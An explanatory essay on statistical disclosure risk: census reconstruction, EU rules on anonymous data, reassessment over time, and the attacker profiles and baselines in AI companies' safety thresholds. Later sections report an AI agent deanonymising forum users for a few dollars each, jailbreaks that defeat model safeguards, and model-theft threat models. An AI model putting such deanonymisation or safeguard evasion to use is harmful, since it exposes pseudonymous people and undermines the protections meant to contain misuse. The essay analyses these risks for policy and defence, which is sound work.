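The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census largely because of an experiment on its own 2010 tables. Overlapping tables can reveal the individual records behind them. Suppose one table shows that a block has one male and one female resident, another shows that one resident is 30 and the other 62, and a third shows one man over 60. The only possible records are a man of 62 and a woman of 30. Jarmin and colleagues quote a state demographer who said that people could already build files of such records from earlier censuses, and that doing so was "just a pain in the neck".

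The Bureau's team did this by computer for the whole country, producing about 309 million records. It reported that 46% of them exactly matched a real person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. When the team linked the reconstructed records to commercial databases containing names, it correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested how well someone could do by guessing. They generated random combinations of age and sex and found that about 53% matched someone on a given block, because many blocks have enough residents to make a chance match likely. When they also gave every invented person the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41% still matched on everything. They compared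 the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. The Bureau's reconstruction matched 46%, which looks like a gain of about five percentage points over random guessing.

That control group already had some information, because a guesser needs published census figures to know which race is most common on a block. Jarmin and colleagues use the example of Montana, where 89% of residents in 2010 were white, to raise the question of whether those figures should count as part of the baseline. Anyone who assumes that a Montanan is white will usually be right, but they learn nothing about how that person differs from other Montanans.

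Bureau researchers and their colleagues answered in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They reported that an attacker could verify, from published data alone, that the reconstruction was perfect for 70% of blocks, where 97 million people lived. They then looked at 3.4 million people in those blocks who were unique in age and sex and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one. Guessing the most common race or ethnicity would be wrong for all of them, but inferences from the reconstruction were correct 95% of the time.

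This is much better evidence of a threat than the original 46%, because chance can't explain it. It also shows that the national average was a poor summary of the risk. For most people a guess did nearly as well as the reconstruction, but the reconstruction exposed members of small minorities on their block, whom guessing would not have exposed. Even so, the published tables contained only a few basic facts about each person, and an attacker who already knew a neighbour's race would have gained little by confirming it.

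### Does planning for the worst case make agencies refuse?

In *User-centred threat identification for anonymised microdata*, Hafner, Lenz and the economist Felix Ritchie object to the way agencies imagine intruders. They describe the typical intruder in the research literature as malicious, with practically unlimited time and a database almost as good as the agency's own. Some software uses the agency's confidential file as the intruder's database. They accept that these assumptions help researchers compare methods of protection under equal conditions, but argue that agencies then treat the results as estimates of real danger.

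Hafner, Lenz and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence-based, context-sensitive, user-centred, risk-managed SDC planning*, link the habit to a preference for refusal. They asked audiences of government data professionals whether an agency should release data unless release is shown to be unsafe, or withhold data unless release is shown to be safe. Usually, between eight and nine in ten preferred to start from release, but about the same proportion said their own organisation started from refusal. The two rules would be equivalent if everybody knew what was safe, but in practice nobody does. An official who releases data takes the blame for a breach, while other people get the benefits of research.

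These critics draw their evidence mainly from facilities where approved researchers analyse confidential data. One facility recorded about six thousand visits over ten years, with three deliberate breaches of the rules and around ten honest mistakes. The researchers who deliberately broke the rules wanted to avoid inconvenient procedures, not to identify anyone. In the most serious case the critics describe, a group downloaded a dataset piece by piece over several months so they could work on it at their own desks. The 2015 paper therefore suggests planning for an "idiot" instead of an intruder.

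Hafner, Lenz and Ritchie tried this on a European survey of business innovation, which the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, supplies to licensed researchers. The previous method had altered every value of every continuous variable, such as turnover. They instead asked how an honest researcher might reveal a company by accident, for instance by publishing a table in which one firm dominates a cell. They altered 0.53% of the turnover values and left the other original continuous variables almost untouched. Eurostat accepted the method. However, the improved data did not attract more users, so the case shows that the old method made the data less accurate but doesn't show how much research it had prevented.

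The standard defence of worst-case planning, as its critics report it, is that protection against a determined expert also protects against anyone less capable. Jarmin and colleagues, answering other opponents, point out that a lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety when successful attackers have no reason to announce themselves. They add that the Census Bureau generally doesn't confirm publicly that a suspected breach was real. Hafner, Lenz and Ritchie reply that people who manage confidential data form a small community and discuss their problems freely, and that nobody can plan around undiscovered breaches.

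The critics' case is strongest for data that go only to approved researchers. An agency can check that a researcher works for a university, make them sign a contract and exclude them if they break it. Six thousand visits by approved researchers are little evidence of how strangers would behave with a file that anybody can download. The critics concede that for public files one sufficiently malicious person, now or in the future, could be enough. They still reject protecting against every conceivable attack, because no law requires it. Under German law, for example, data count as anonymous if identifying someone would cost more than the information is worth.

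### Personal data for one holder and not for another

European Union data protection law applies only to personal data, meaning information about a person who can be identified. Lawyers long disagreed about who must be able to identify that person. On an absolute reading, a file is personal data for everyone if anyone in the world can link it to a person. On a relative reading, whether it is personal data depends on who holds it.

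In *Breyer* (2016), the EU Court of Justice examined the means of identification available to a particular holder of data, including help that the holder could reasonably obtain from others. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing their visitors' internet addresses. His internet provider assigned him a new address for each connection, so the government couldn't tell from the address alone who he was, although the provider could. The Court held that the address was personal data for the government if the government had legal means of identifying him with the provider's help, as German law appeared to allow after a cyberattack. The address would not be personal data if the law prohibited identification, or if identification took so much time, money and labour that the risk was insignificant.

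*EDPS v SRB*, which the Court decided in September 2025, concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. The SRB replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

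The Court held that coded data can be personal for the SRB, which keeps the key, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the authors. The SRB's duty to inform people arises when it collects their data, so the Court judged that duty at that time and from the SRB's point of view. Deloitte's later inability to identify anyone was irrelevant. The Court therefore accepted the relative reading but fixed whose knowledge counts, and at what date, for a particular duty. Otherwise an organisation could avoid telling people about a transfer by arguing that the recipient couldn't identify them.

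In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the relative reading into the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed text, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree before the change could become law. In February 2026 the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, urged them to reject it, arguing that the wording went further than the Court's judgments and would significantly narrow what counts as personal data.

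## How is disclosure risk reassessed after data have been released?

In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court judged the SRB's duty as of the day it collected the comments. But an agency that publishes a file can't assess the disclosure risk only once, because the file may circulate for decades while potential attackers get new information and better tools.

In 2006 the film company Netflix published a file of ratings by 500,000 subscribers, which it considered anonymous. Netflix added nothing to the file afterwards, but researchers worked out how to match it with the Internet Movie Database, a public website where people also rate films. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK regulator's current guidance, they found the records of known users and uncovered their apparent political preferences.

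### Why the risk from an unchanged file moves

Disclosure risk rises when outside data appear that an intruder can match with the released file. *The future of statistical disclosure control* describes how computers became accessible to researchers in the 1980s, while many more organisations began to hold data about individuals. Each of these organisations was a potential intruder with the resources to attack other people's files. Old records can also become available for matching. Altman, Wood and colleagues (2018), in *Practical approaches to big data privacy over time*, point out that property and criminal records from decades ago are now going online, where people can use them in ways their creators probably never imagined.

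Disclosure risk falls as the facts in the file go out of date. Someone who has red hair today may not have it in 30 years, so hair colour becomes less useful for identifying them. Altman and colleagues call this protection weak because other characteristics, such as DNA, hardly change.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. A survey file gives each person's year of birth, region and occupation. An intruder who knows only people's birth years and regions finds that 200 people fit one record, so a guess has a 0.5% chance of being right. Ten years later, a networking website lists everybody's current occupation, and only four people fit. If nobody had changed occupation, a guess would now have a 25% chance of being right. But half the people in the survey have changed, so the right person is among the four only half the time, and the chance is 12.5%. The age of the data has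 halved the risk, but the risk is still 25 times what it was at the start.

If a library then scans a trade directory from the year of the survey and puts it online, the intruder can look up what work people did at the time, and the chance goes back up to 25%. Ageing therefore protects people from an intruder with current information, but not from one whose records have the same date as the file.

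Altman and colleagues divide the risk into identifiability, threats (such as a breach or a harmful new use of the data), and vulnerability, which is roughly how badly a disclosure would hurt the person. They reviewed research on privacy and on long-term studies, and rated how three features of data affect each part. *Age* is the time between collecting the data and analysing them. *Period* is how long an organisation keeps measuring the same people, and *frequency* is how often it does so.

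| An increase in | Identifiability | Threats | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Falls slightly | Rise moderately | Falls moderately |
| Period | Rises slightly | Rise moderately | No clear effect found |
| Frequency | Rises sharply | Rise slightly | No clear effect found |

Once an agency has released a file, its period and frequency stay fixed, and only its age increases. Vulnerability falls with age because old facts usually do less harm. A person's school grades matter less 30 years after they leave school, and most consequences can't affect someone who has died, although they may still affect that person's children. But threats grow, because long storage leaves more time for a breach and for new uses. The Framingham Heart Study, for example, has followed a group of Americans and their descendants since 1948. About 35 years after it began, researchers started to analyse DNA from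 the participants' blood, a use that nobody could have taken into account when the first of them joined.

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they don't show whether the total risk rises or falls. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), however, says in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which it opened for public consultation in July 2026, that the likelihood of re-identification "typically increases over time" because techniques improve and more outside information becomes available. This is compatible with the slight fall in the table, which mainly reflects the ageing of the facts. In the invented example, too, ageing lowered the risk, but other changes raised the total.

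### What the rules say about dates

Recital 26 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, part of the preamble that guides interpretation of the law, explains when a person counts as identifiable. Organisations should consider the means somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and "the available technology at the time of the processing and technological developments". UK law has the same wording. An organisation must therefore consider both current technology and future developments, but the recital doesn't specify how far ahead to look. The European Data Protection Board limits this to reasonably foreseeable developments.

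In the EDPB's view, anonymous data become personal again if the likelihood of identification stops being insignificant, and the organisation in charge of them is accountable for what it does with them from then on. The EDPB calls periodic reassessment "good practice" but doesn't set an interval. It also doesn't expect organisations to repeat an assessment just because the new guidelines replace the 2014 criteria, but this exemption is no defence if new technology has made the people in a file identifiable.

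The ICO is somewhat stricter. An organisation that decides its data are anonymous must document the decision and "keep this under review as technologies and the processing change over time". The ICO doesn't set an interval either, but advises reviewing highly sensitive or regularly updated data more often than static data. It also lists events that should prompt a new assessment:

- a new attack or vulnerability affects the protections in use
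- someone releases a dataset that makes linking or inference easier
- the organisation is about to give new recipients access
- the purpose of the data changes

This ties the review to changes in the risk instead of a fixed schedule, but the organisation has to notice those changes. It will hear from a new recipient, who has to ask for access, but a lender that starts recording its customers' occupations has no reason to tell the statistical office. The guidance may also change, because the ICO is reviewing it after a new data law in June 2025.

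How often an assessment needs updating also depends on how closely it looks at particular recipients. The EDPB describes a contextual approach, which considers what each likely recipient could do, and a simplified approach, which ignores the differences between recipients and assumes that if a method of identification exists, somebody will be able to use it. The simplified approach may lead an organisation to protect data that no actual recipient could link to a person, while the contextual approach may lead it to call data anonymous because the organisation doesn't know what one of the recipients has.

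The EDPB recommends safety margins for contextual assessments because a recipient's abilities may change. For example, a leak elsewhere could give them a database they didn't have. This is a disadvantage of judging risk relative to the recipient, since an assessment that depends on more facts about particular people can go out of date in more ways.

US health privacy rules also give hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify patient records, after which they may share them freely. They can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and exact dates, provided they don't actually know that what remains could identify someone. Or they can have an expert determine that there is only a "very small" risk that "an anticipated recipient" could identify a patient by combining the records with other reasonably available information.

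The rules don't require an expert's determination to have an expiry date, but some experts set one anyway, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). They estimate how computing power and access to other data will change, and certify the data for a period in which they expect the protection to hold. These forecasts can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a change in the price of public records. HHS notes that voter registers were free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin. An expert might reasonably consider the same patient records safer in Wisconsin, but the state could remove that protection by dropping its fee.

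When a certificate expires, an expert needs to check whether future releases, such as monthly reports to the same recipient, require more protection. HHS adds that expiry doesn't by itself mean that records already sent have become unsafe. The agency doesn't say what happens if the new check finds that the old method no longer works. Foley & Lardner noted in *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* that the earlier records might then be riskier than on the day of release, and that the hospital's legal exposure was unclear.

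Reviews at fixed intervals are more common in ongoing research. Altman and colleagues reported in 2018 that ethics boards reviewed long-term studies at least once a year. Most companies and government agencies, by contrast, considered privacy when they started to collect data but had no procedure for long-term review.

The US census has the most definite release date. The U.S. Census Bureau explains in *The 72-Year Rule* that the government will not release identifiable information about a person to anyone except that person or their legal heir "until 72 years after it was collected for the decennial census". The National Archives opened the 1950 records in April 2022, and the bureau's *Public Census Records* gives April 2032 as the date for the 1960 records.

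The 72-year figure doesn't seem to come from any calculation of risk, although Altman and colleagues explain the rule by saying that officials consider the risk low enough after that time. In 1942 the Census Bureau gave the National Archives its records from 1790 to 1870, and the Archives opened them soon afterwards, according to the National Archives' *Census Records* (2022). The newest of those records were 72 years old. The two agencies adopted the same figure in a 1952 agreement, and Congress made it law in 1978. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the head of the archives told Congress in 1973 that his staff had found no evidence of why the agreement used 72 years. Two years later, his acting successor said that the 1942 release had set the precedent.

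Unlike the others, this rule delays release until disclosure is likely to do less harm. Because the records include people's names, it isn't meant to prevent identification, so nobody has to forecast what computers will be able to do. Some people in the records may still be alive when they are released, since a baby counted in the 1950 census was about 72 when the archives opened those records.

### What an agency can do when a review goes badly

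The ICO gives the example of a researcher who asks a public authority every year for statistics on the people in one of its programmes, broken down by age, sex, religion and nationality. The authority checks the disclosure risk each time and provides the statistics in the first three years. It refuses in the fourth because the programme has fewer participants, a high-profile event has given people a motive to identify them, and news reports have made more information about them public.

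The refusal protects only the fourth year's figures. The news reports may also make the earlier answers, which the authority has already released, easier to match. The ICO warns that after a public release it is "almost impossible" to retract data that turn out to be identifiable. Taking a file off an agency's website doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

Replacing a released file with a safer version may not help. If the old file gave exact ages and the new one gives broad age groups, an intruder who kept the old file still has the exact ages. A new version can also add risk when combined with an earlier one. HHS gives the example of two versions of the same patient records, one with detailed locations and broad age groups and the other with broad locations and exact ages. Each may be safe alone, but someone who could merge them would have both the detailed locations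 and the exact ages. HHS therefore tells experts to check each new version against earlier ones.

Agencies therefore offer different levels of access to their data. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agency must alter microdata very heavily before releasing them to the public, but can offer more detail if legal restrictions apply. It can provide the most detail in a safe centre, a controlled facility where approved users analyse the data and staff check the results before releasing them. Some agencies also offer remote access, which lets users work on the agency's computers from elsewhere, or remote execution, in which users send in a program and receive only its results.

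These arrangements also determine what an agency can still do if the risk rises.

| Form of access | What the user holds | What the agency can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Open file | A copy that they can pass on to anyone | Stop offering the file |
| Licensed file | A copy covered by a contract | Stop issuing the file and demand that users delete their copies |
| Safe centre or remote access | Checked results, while the data stay with the agency | Alter the data or end access |
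| Remote execution | Results of programs that the agency ran | Alter the data or refuse further requests |

A licence offers less control than the table suggests, because the agency has to trust users to delete every copy. The EDPB accepts that contracts can reduce risk but wants organisations to use them only alongside technical measures, because the parties may ignore the terms. Data can leak even from a safe centre. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute keeps patient data under strong security but still assumes that a mistake or a hacker will eventually expose them.

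Graded access lets an agency judge particular recipients and revise that judgement later. But fewer people can use the detailed data, and those who do must apply, sign agreements and sometimes travel. An AI company faces a similar choice. It can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

### An intruder with a language model

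Many people post online under a pseudonym and assume nobody will make the effort to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether that assumption still holds now that AI models can search the web and compare what they find.

Researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the team knew who they were. The team removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked an AI agent to work out who the person was. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong one in 25, so 90% of the names it gave were right. In nearly all the other cases it declined to answer. In two smaller tests on Reddit users, it correctly identified between 25% and 52% of people, and between 72% and 90% of its answers were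 right.

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, and the experiments together cost less than $2,000. In the slow intruder test from *The future of statistical disclosure control*, testers spent roughly five hours per person gathering information. The tasks differed, because the testers started from known people and the agent from an anonymous description, but a few dollars is far less than the price of five hours of skilled work. Lermen and colleagues don't think the models necessarily notice anything that a good investigator would miss. The main change is the lower cost, since the expense used to limit such searches to a few valuable targets.

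Another test compared the language models with an older method adapted from the attack on the Netflix data. Each had to link Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profiles in a large set, with at least 99% of its matches correct. The older method found 0.1% of the people and the language models found 45.1%. On a harder task, linking the accounts of people who discussed films in different parts of Reddit, the models found only 2.8% and the older method found nobody.

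The high figures probably overstate the danger to a typical user. People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, and they may reveal more in their posts than someone who is. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Every account in the main linking tests also had a true match in the set, which a real attacker couldn't count on. But the study dates from February 2026, and AI models have improved since then.

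The AI company Anthropic released interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues had their agent try to identify the scientists in 33 interviews that discussed past research. It offered 11 names, and the team judged nine to be right. Li's earlier study had identified six people from 24 of the interviews, about the same proportion. In both studies, the researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so the true success rates are uncertain. Even so, these interviews are a better guide to the risk from published data than the Hacker News profiles, because the team didn't select people who had already revealed who they were.

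None of these tests used census tables or survey files, which contain coded answers rather than the stray personal details people mention in conversation. Language models are more likely to increase the disclosure risk of such files by making auxiliary information easier to collect. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of running known attacks and of combining facts from several public sources. The ICO asks organisations to test their data against a motivated intruder, a reasonably competent person whose obvious sources now include AI chatbots as well as libraries and the electoral roll. The description of this person has hardly changed since 2012, but such a person can now do much more.

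Older intruder tests are weak evidence about present risk. Internet searches contributed almost nothing in the test of the 2011 British census tables, but the intruders had only half a day each and did their own searching. A new test with AI agents might give a different result, but the Office for National Statistics couldn't take back tables that people have already downloaded.

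## Which attackers and which comparison dates do AI safety policies name?

A statistical agency can decide which intruder to protect a table against before publishing it. The largest AI companies make a similar choice in their safety policies, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Each policy contains thresholds that describe what a model might enable somebody to do. If a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers or better protection against theft of the model.

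### Three sets of thresholds

The companies describe attackers in most detail in their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The current versions are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in effect from July 2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (dated May 2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (published April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | To do what | Compared with |
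|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Develop and use new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | Having to recruit such a specialist, for example with only the best AI of 2023 |
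| OpenAI, tier 2 | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, tier 3 | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle without human help | Not stated |
| Google, tracked level | Attackers with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks that do significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
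| Google, critical level | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

Anthropic describes its second attacker in the most detail. Its footnotes describe a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. The model would replace specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. Anthropic says it chose the kind of team that would be realistic for an actual attacker. Google doesn't define "low to medium" resources. Neither of its levels covers attackers with more than that, so a model that helped only a wealthy state's weapons programme would cross neither level.

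OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its governance framework explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, while its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy, with thresholds called High and Critical. AI Lab Watch's newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the 2025 definition of High for biology and chemistry, which includes a comparison with 2021. A year later, OpenAI used the same wording for tier 2 of the governance framework.

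After an unreleased model showed signs of reaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would "evolve" the older policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the policy dated back to 2023. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with two new models in November, still has separate sections on High and Critical biological capabilities.

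### What the profiles leave out

These thresholds cover only part of Elliot and Dale's checklist for an attack on census data. They specify the attacker's means (training and money) and goal (a weapon), and the baseline covers the checklist's question about easier alternatives. They do not describe the attacker's motive, how many such attackers there are or how likely any of them is to try.

Motive affects what counts as success, as it did for the journalist and the database holder in the census scenarios. A person who wants attention may be satisfied with a frightening threat, but a group that wants mass casualties needs a working weapon. Anthropic's thresholds cover only weapons with catastrophic potential, so they fit the group much better than the person who wants attention.

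The number of attackers can change which profile deserves the most concern. In an invented example, 1,000 people with basic training want to carry out an attack, and a model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. The model also raises the chance for each of five well-resourced teams from 10% to 40%.

| | Successes the model adds if everyone tries | Successes it adds if one novice in ten and every team tries |
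|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices | 4 | 0.4 |
| 5 teams | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If everybody tries, the model does more damage through the novices, and a company should concentrate on stopping them, but the five teams matter more if most novices never try. The model and the attackers' abilities are the same in both columns.

A company could defend leaving out the probability of an attempt by saying that a threshold is a trigger for safeguards and doesn't need to be an estimate of risk. The company would then be assuming that somebody will try, as statistical agencies often do. That assumption is cautious about a single attacker, but the company can't use it to decide which of two profiles should get more attention, because it leaves open whether to expect five attackers or a thousand.

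Some of the missing information appears elsewhere in the policies. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard at the time did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It reasoned that the danger from existing weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft. The few employees capable of stealing a model therefore made little difference to the risk. This argument about the number of attackers appears only in the policy's list of past changes.

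OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of chemical and biological harm, but its framework does not include those estimates. The company counts harm as severe if one incident causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Google considers attempted misuse at a later stage, after a model has reached one of the company's levels. It then decides whether the safeguards are good enough based partly on how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It requires stronger safeguards if attempts are common and may accept weaker ones if they are rare.

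There is little evidence for such judgements. In a report on its Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind says it built its attack scenarios from published research, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's views. It calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data", and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to examine first. The statisticians' dispute about unseen breaches also applies here. People would probably notice a successful biological attack, unlike a quiet match between two databases, but a company might never hear about an attempt that failed or was still in preparation.

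An attacker profile also affects how well a company protects the model itself. Google recommends a moderately high level of security for a model at its critical level, partly because the attackers who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. It expects them to be less capable than a class of attacker, defined by the research organisation RAND, that includes organised cybercrime groups.

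This reasoning works if the thief and the user are the same person. But a skilled group with no interest in biology could steal the model for money or prestige and post it online, where anyone could download it. Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, and its recommended measures are meant to resist insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. An assessor therefore needs at least two profiles, one of whoever uses the model and one of whoever makes it available.

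### One model, two verdicts

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated its threshold for existing weapons as met and its threshold for new weapons as not met. The model's knowledge and possible answers were the same in both judgments.

If a model explains standard laboratory science as well as a good university teacher, for example, a graduate with no research experience might get past a problem that would otherwise have stopped them. A team with several recent doctorates would gain almost nothing, because it already understands the explanation. The team lacks the judgement of somebody who has solved problems that no textbook covers, and a model could be an excellent teacher without having that judgement.

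The thresholds differ in more than the attacker. One covers existing weapons and the other new ones, and they require different amounts of help. A model crosses the first threshold if it can "significantly help" people, but crosses the second only if it can "functionally substitute for" scarce human expertise. If a model cut the team's work from four years to two but the team still had to recruit a specialist, most people would call that significant help, yet the model would not cross the second threshold. Comparing the two verdicts therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker profile.

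Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that Anthropic had narrowed the second threshold. Anthropic had revised it in May 2026, shortly before the Mythos 5 verdict, "to better track the threat model of concern". The policy's history supports his objection, at least over a longer period. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. Halving a programme's working time would plausibly have met that threshold, but the present wording requires the model to take the specialist's place.

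There is a reasonable case for the narrower wording. A capable model helps scientists with almost everything, so a threshold based on help alone is vague and may not distinguish an ordinary research assistant from a dangerous one. Lewis and colleagues argued that the hardest piece of a harmful project to find is also the most hazardous. If that piece is the specialist, a model that replaces the specialist increases the danger far more than one that saves a team reading time.

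The case depends on Anthropic's claim that scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to new weapons. If lack of money and time holds teams back just as much, a model could make an attack much more likely without replacing any experts. A company that revises a threshold shortly before applying it also gives readers reason to suspect that it fitted the threshold to the model, even if it didn't. Readers could judge this better if the company also published the result under the previous wording.

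The second verdict has a limited practical effect because Anthropic already applies its main protections under the first threshold. If a model crossed the second one, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends that the whole industry go further, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat the safeguards or steal the model, but it doesn't commit to doing this on its own.

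Companies can still reach different verdicts from similar profiles. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both GPT-6.2 models are rated High for biology and chemistry, a rating that concerns novices. Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, told Axios in July that no Google model had reached the company's critical level (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

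This doesn't necessarily mean that Google's models were less capable. Google's threshold requires additional expected harm on a severe scale, which depends on how many people try to cause harm as well as on what they can do. OpenAI's requires only that the model can give novices meaningful help. OpenAI also sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it can't rule this out, so a High rating may not mean that the company has shown that novices benefit.

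### Attacker tiers in cyber risk

OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the attacker becomes less important at each step. In tier 1, the model offers about as much as public resources do, or gives material technical help to people already running attacks with known methods. In tier 2, it gives small organisations a substantial advantage by removing the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks they can run. In tier 3, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal.

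In the lock example, tier 3 is a machine that opens the door for anyone who asks. The locksmith, the burglar and the child would all get in, so the owner would learn little from assessing their skills. Similarly, the training described in an attacker profile matters much less for the part of OpenAI's biological tier 3 that concerns a model working without human intervention. An attacker still needs a motive and access to the model and, in biology, access to suitable equipment.

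When an AI model still depends on a skilled user, an assessor can estimate its effect on each kind of attacker separately. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyber risk and broke each attack into steps. Human experts and language models simulating experts then estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do.

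The companies' biological thresholds omit two of these four quantities, the number of attackers and the frequency of attacks. Estimating each quantity separately also shows how a model increases the risk. In an invented example, 200 amateurs each make one attempt a year and succeed 1% of the time, which gives two successful attacks a year. If AI makes the work easy enough that another 200 people join in, the total rises to four. A professional group makes ten attempts a year and succeeds in half of them. If AI lets the group make twenty attempts at the same success rate, its total rises from five to ten.

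A test that measured only the chance of success per attempt would show no uplift in either case, even though the number of successful attacks has doubled in both. The two cases also call for different defences. A company might deter amateurs by checking who its users are, while the professionals' targets would need to cope with more attacks.

This detail requires more estimates, and experts may have little to base them on. The method also suits cyberattacks better than biological ones. Attackers try to break into computers every day, so there are records of how often they try and succeed. Biological attacks are so rare that similar figures would be based almost entirely on opinion.

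### A fixed date for comparison

The companies also differ on what the attacker would have without the model. OpenAI uses 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so the novices in its comparison have no modern chatbot. Anthropic gives 2023 as an example, which would let the team use the first version of GPT-4 and similar models. Google doesn't name a year, but excludes generative AI altogether.

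A fixed comparison date keeps the standard from changing. If a model released in 2026 crosses the threshold, an equally capable one released in 2028 will too, no matter what other companies have released in between. This is particularly useful for Anthropic's second threshold. Without a date, once one dangerous model was on the market, a team would no longer "otherwise" need to recruit a specialist, because it could use that model instead. An equally capable later model would therefore not count as replacing a specialist.

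Comparing today's novices with those of 2021 becomes more hypothetical every year. Researchers can forbid one group to use chatbots, but search engines now display AI-written summaries, and many websites contain text produced with AI. Participants may also have used AI throughout their education, so even a group that works offline does not have the knowledge of a typical novice in 2021.

Comparing against a past date also excludes new tools other than AI. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment came out in 2024. A novice in 2026 who has both the equipment and a model will do better than a novice with only the tools of 2021, and a careless assessor would credit the model with the whole improvement. To avoid this, the assessor has to give both groups the same equipment and apply the old date only to AI. Google's wording has the advantage of singling out generative AI from the start, but generative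 AI is becoming part of so many other tools that it's increasingly hard to say what would remain without it.

A threshold based on a fixed date also becomes less useful once models are well above it, because every new model crosses it. The company still has to keep its safeguards, but it can no longer use the threshold to distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. It then needs a second, higher threshold, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, or a direct estimate of the remaining risk.

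Other evaluators use a baseline without a date. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model makes non-experts materially better at planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse "relative to public tools alone". This comparison is close to the choice an actual attacker faces. But an assessor using it must decide whether the public tools include AI models that anyone can use. If they do, the baseline rises whenever a company releases a better public model.

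### Can one release excuse the next?

The case for comparing AI with what is already available became prominent in a debate about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics often pointed to dangerous things people could do with such a model without asking whether they could do them without it, for instance with a search engine. They proposed that a risk assessment should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and then look for evidence of what open models add. It should also consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

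They concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. This didn't show that the models were safe. Their method could also count against open models, since they judged that such models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people.

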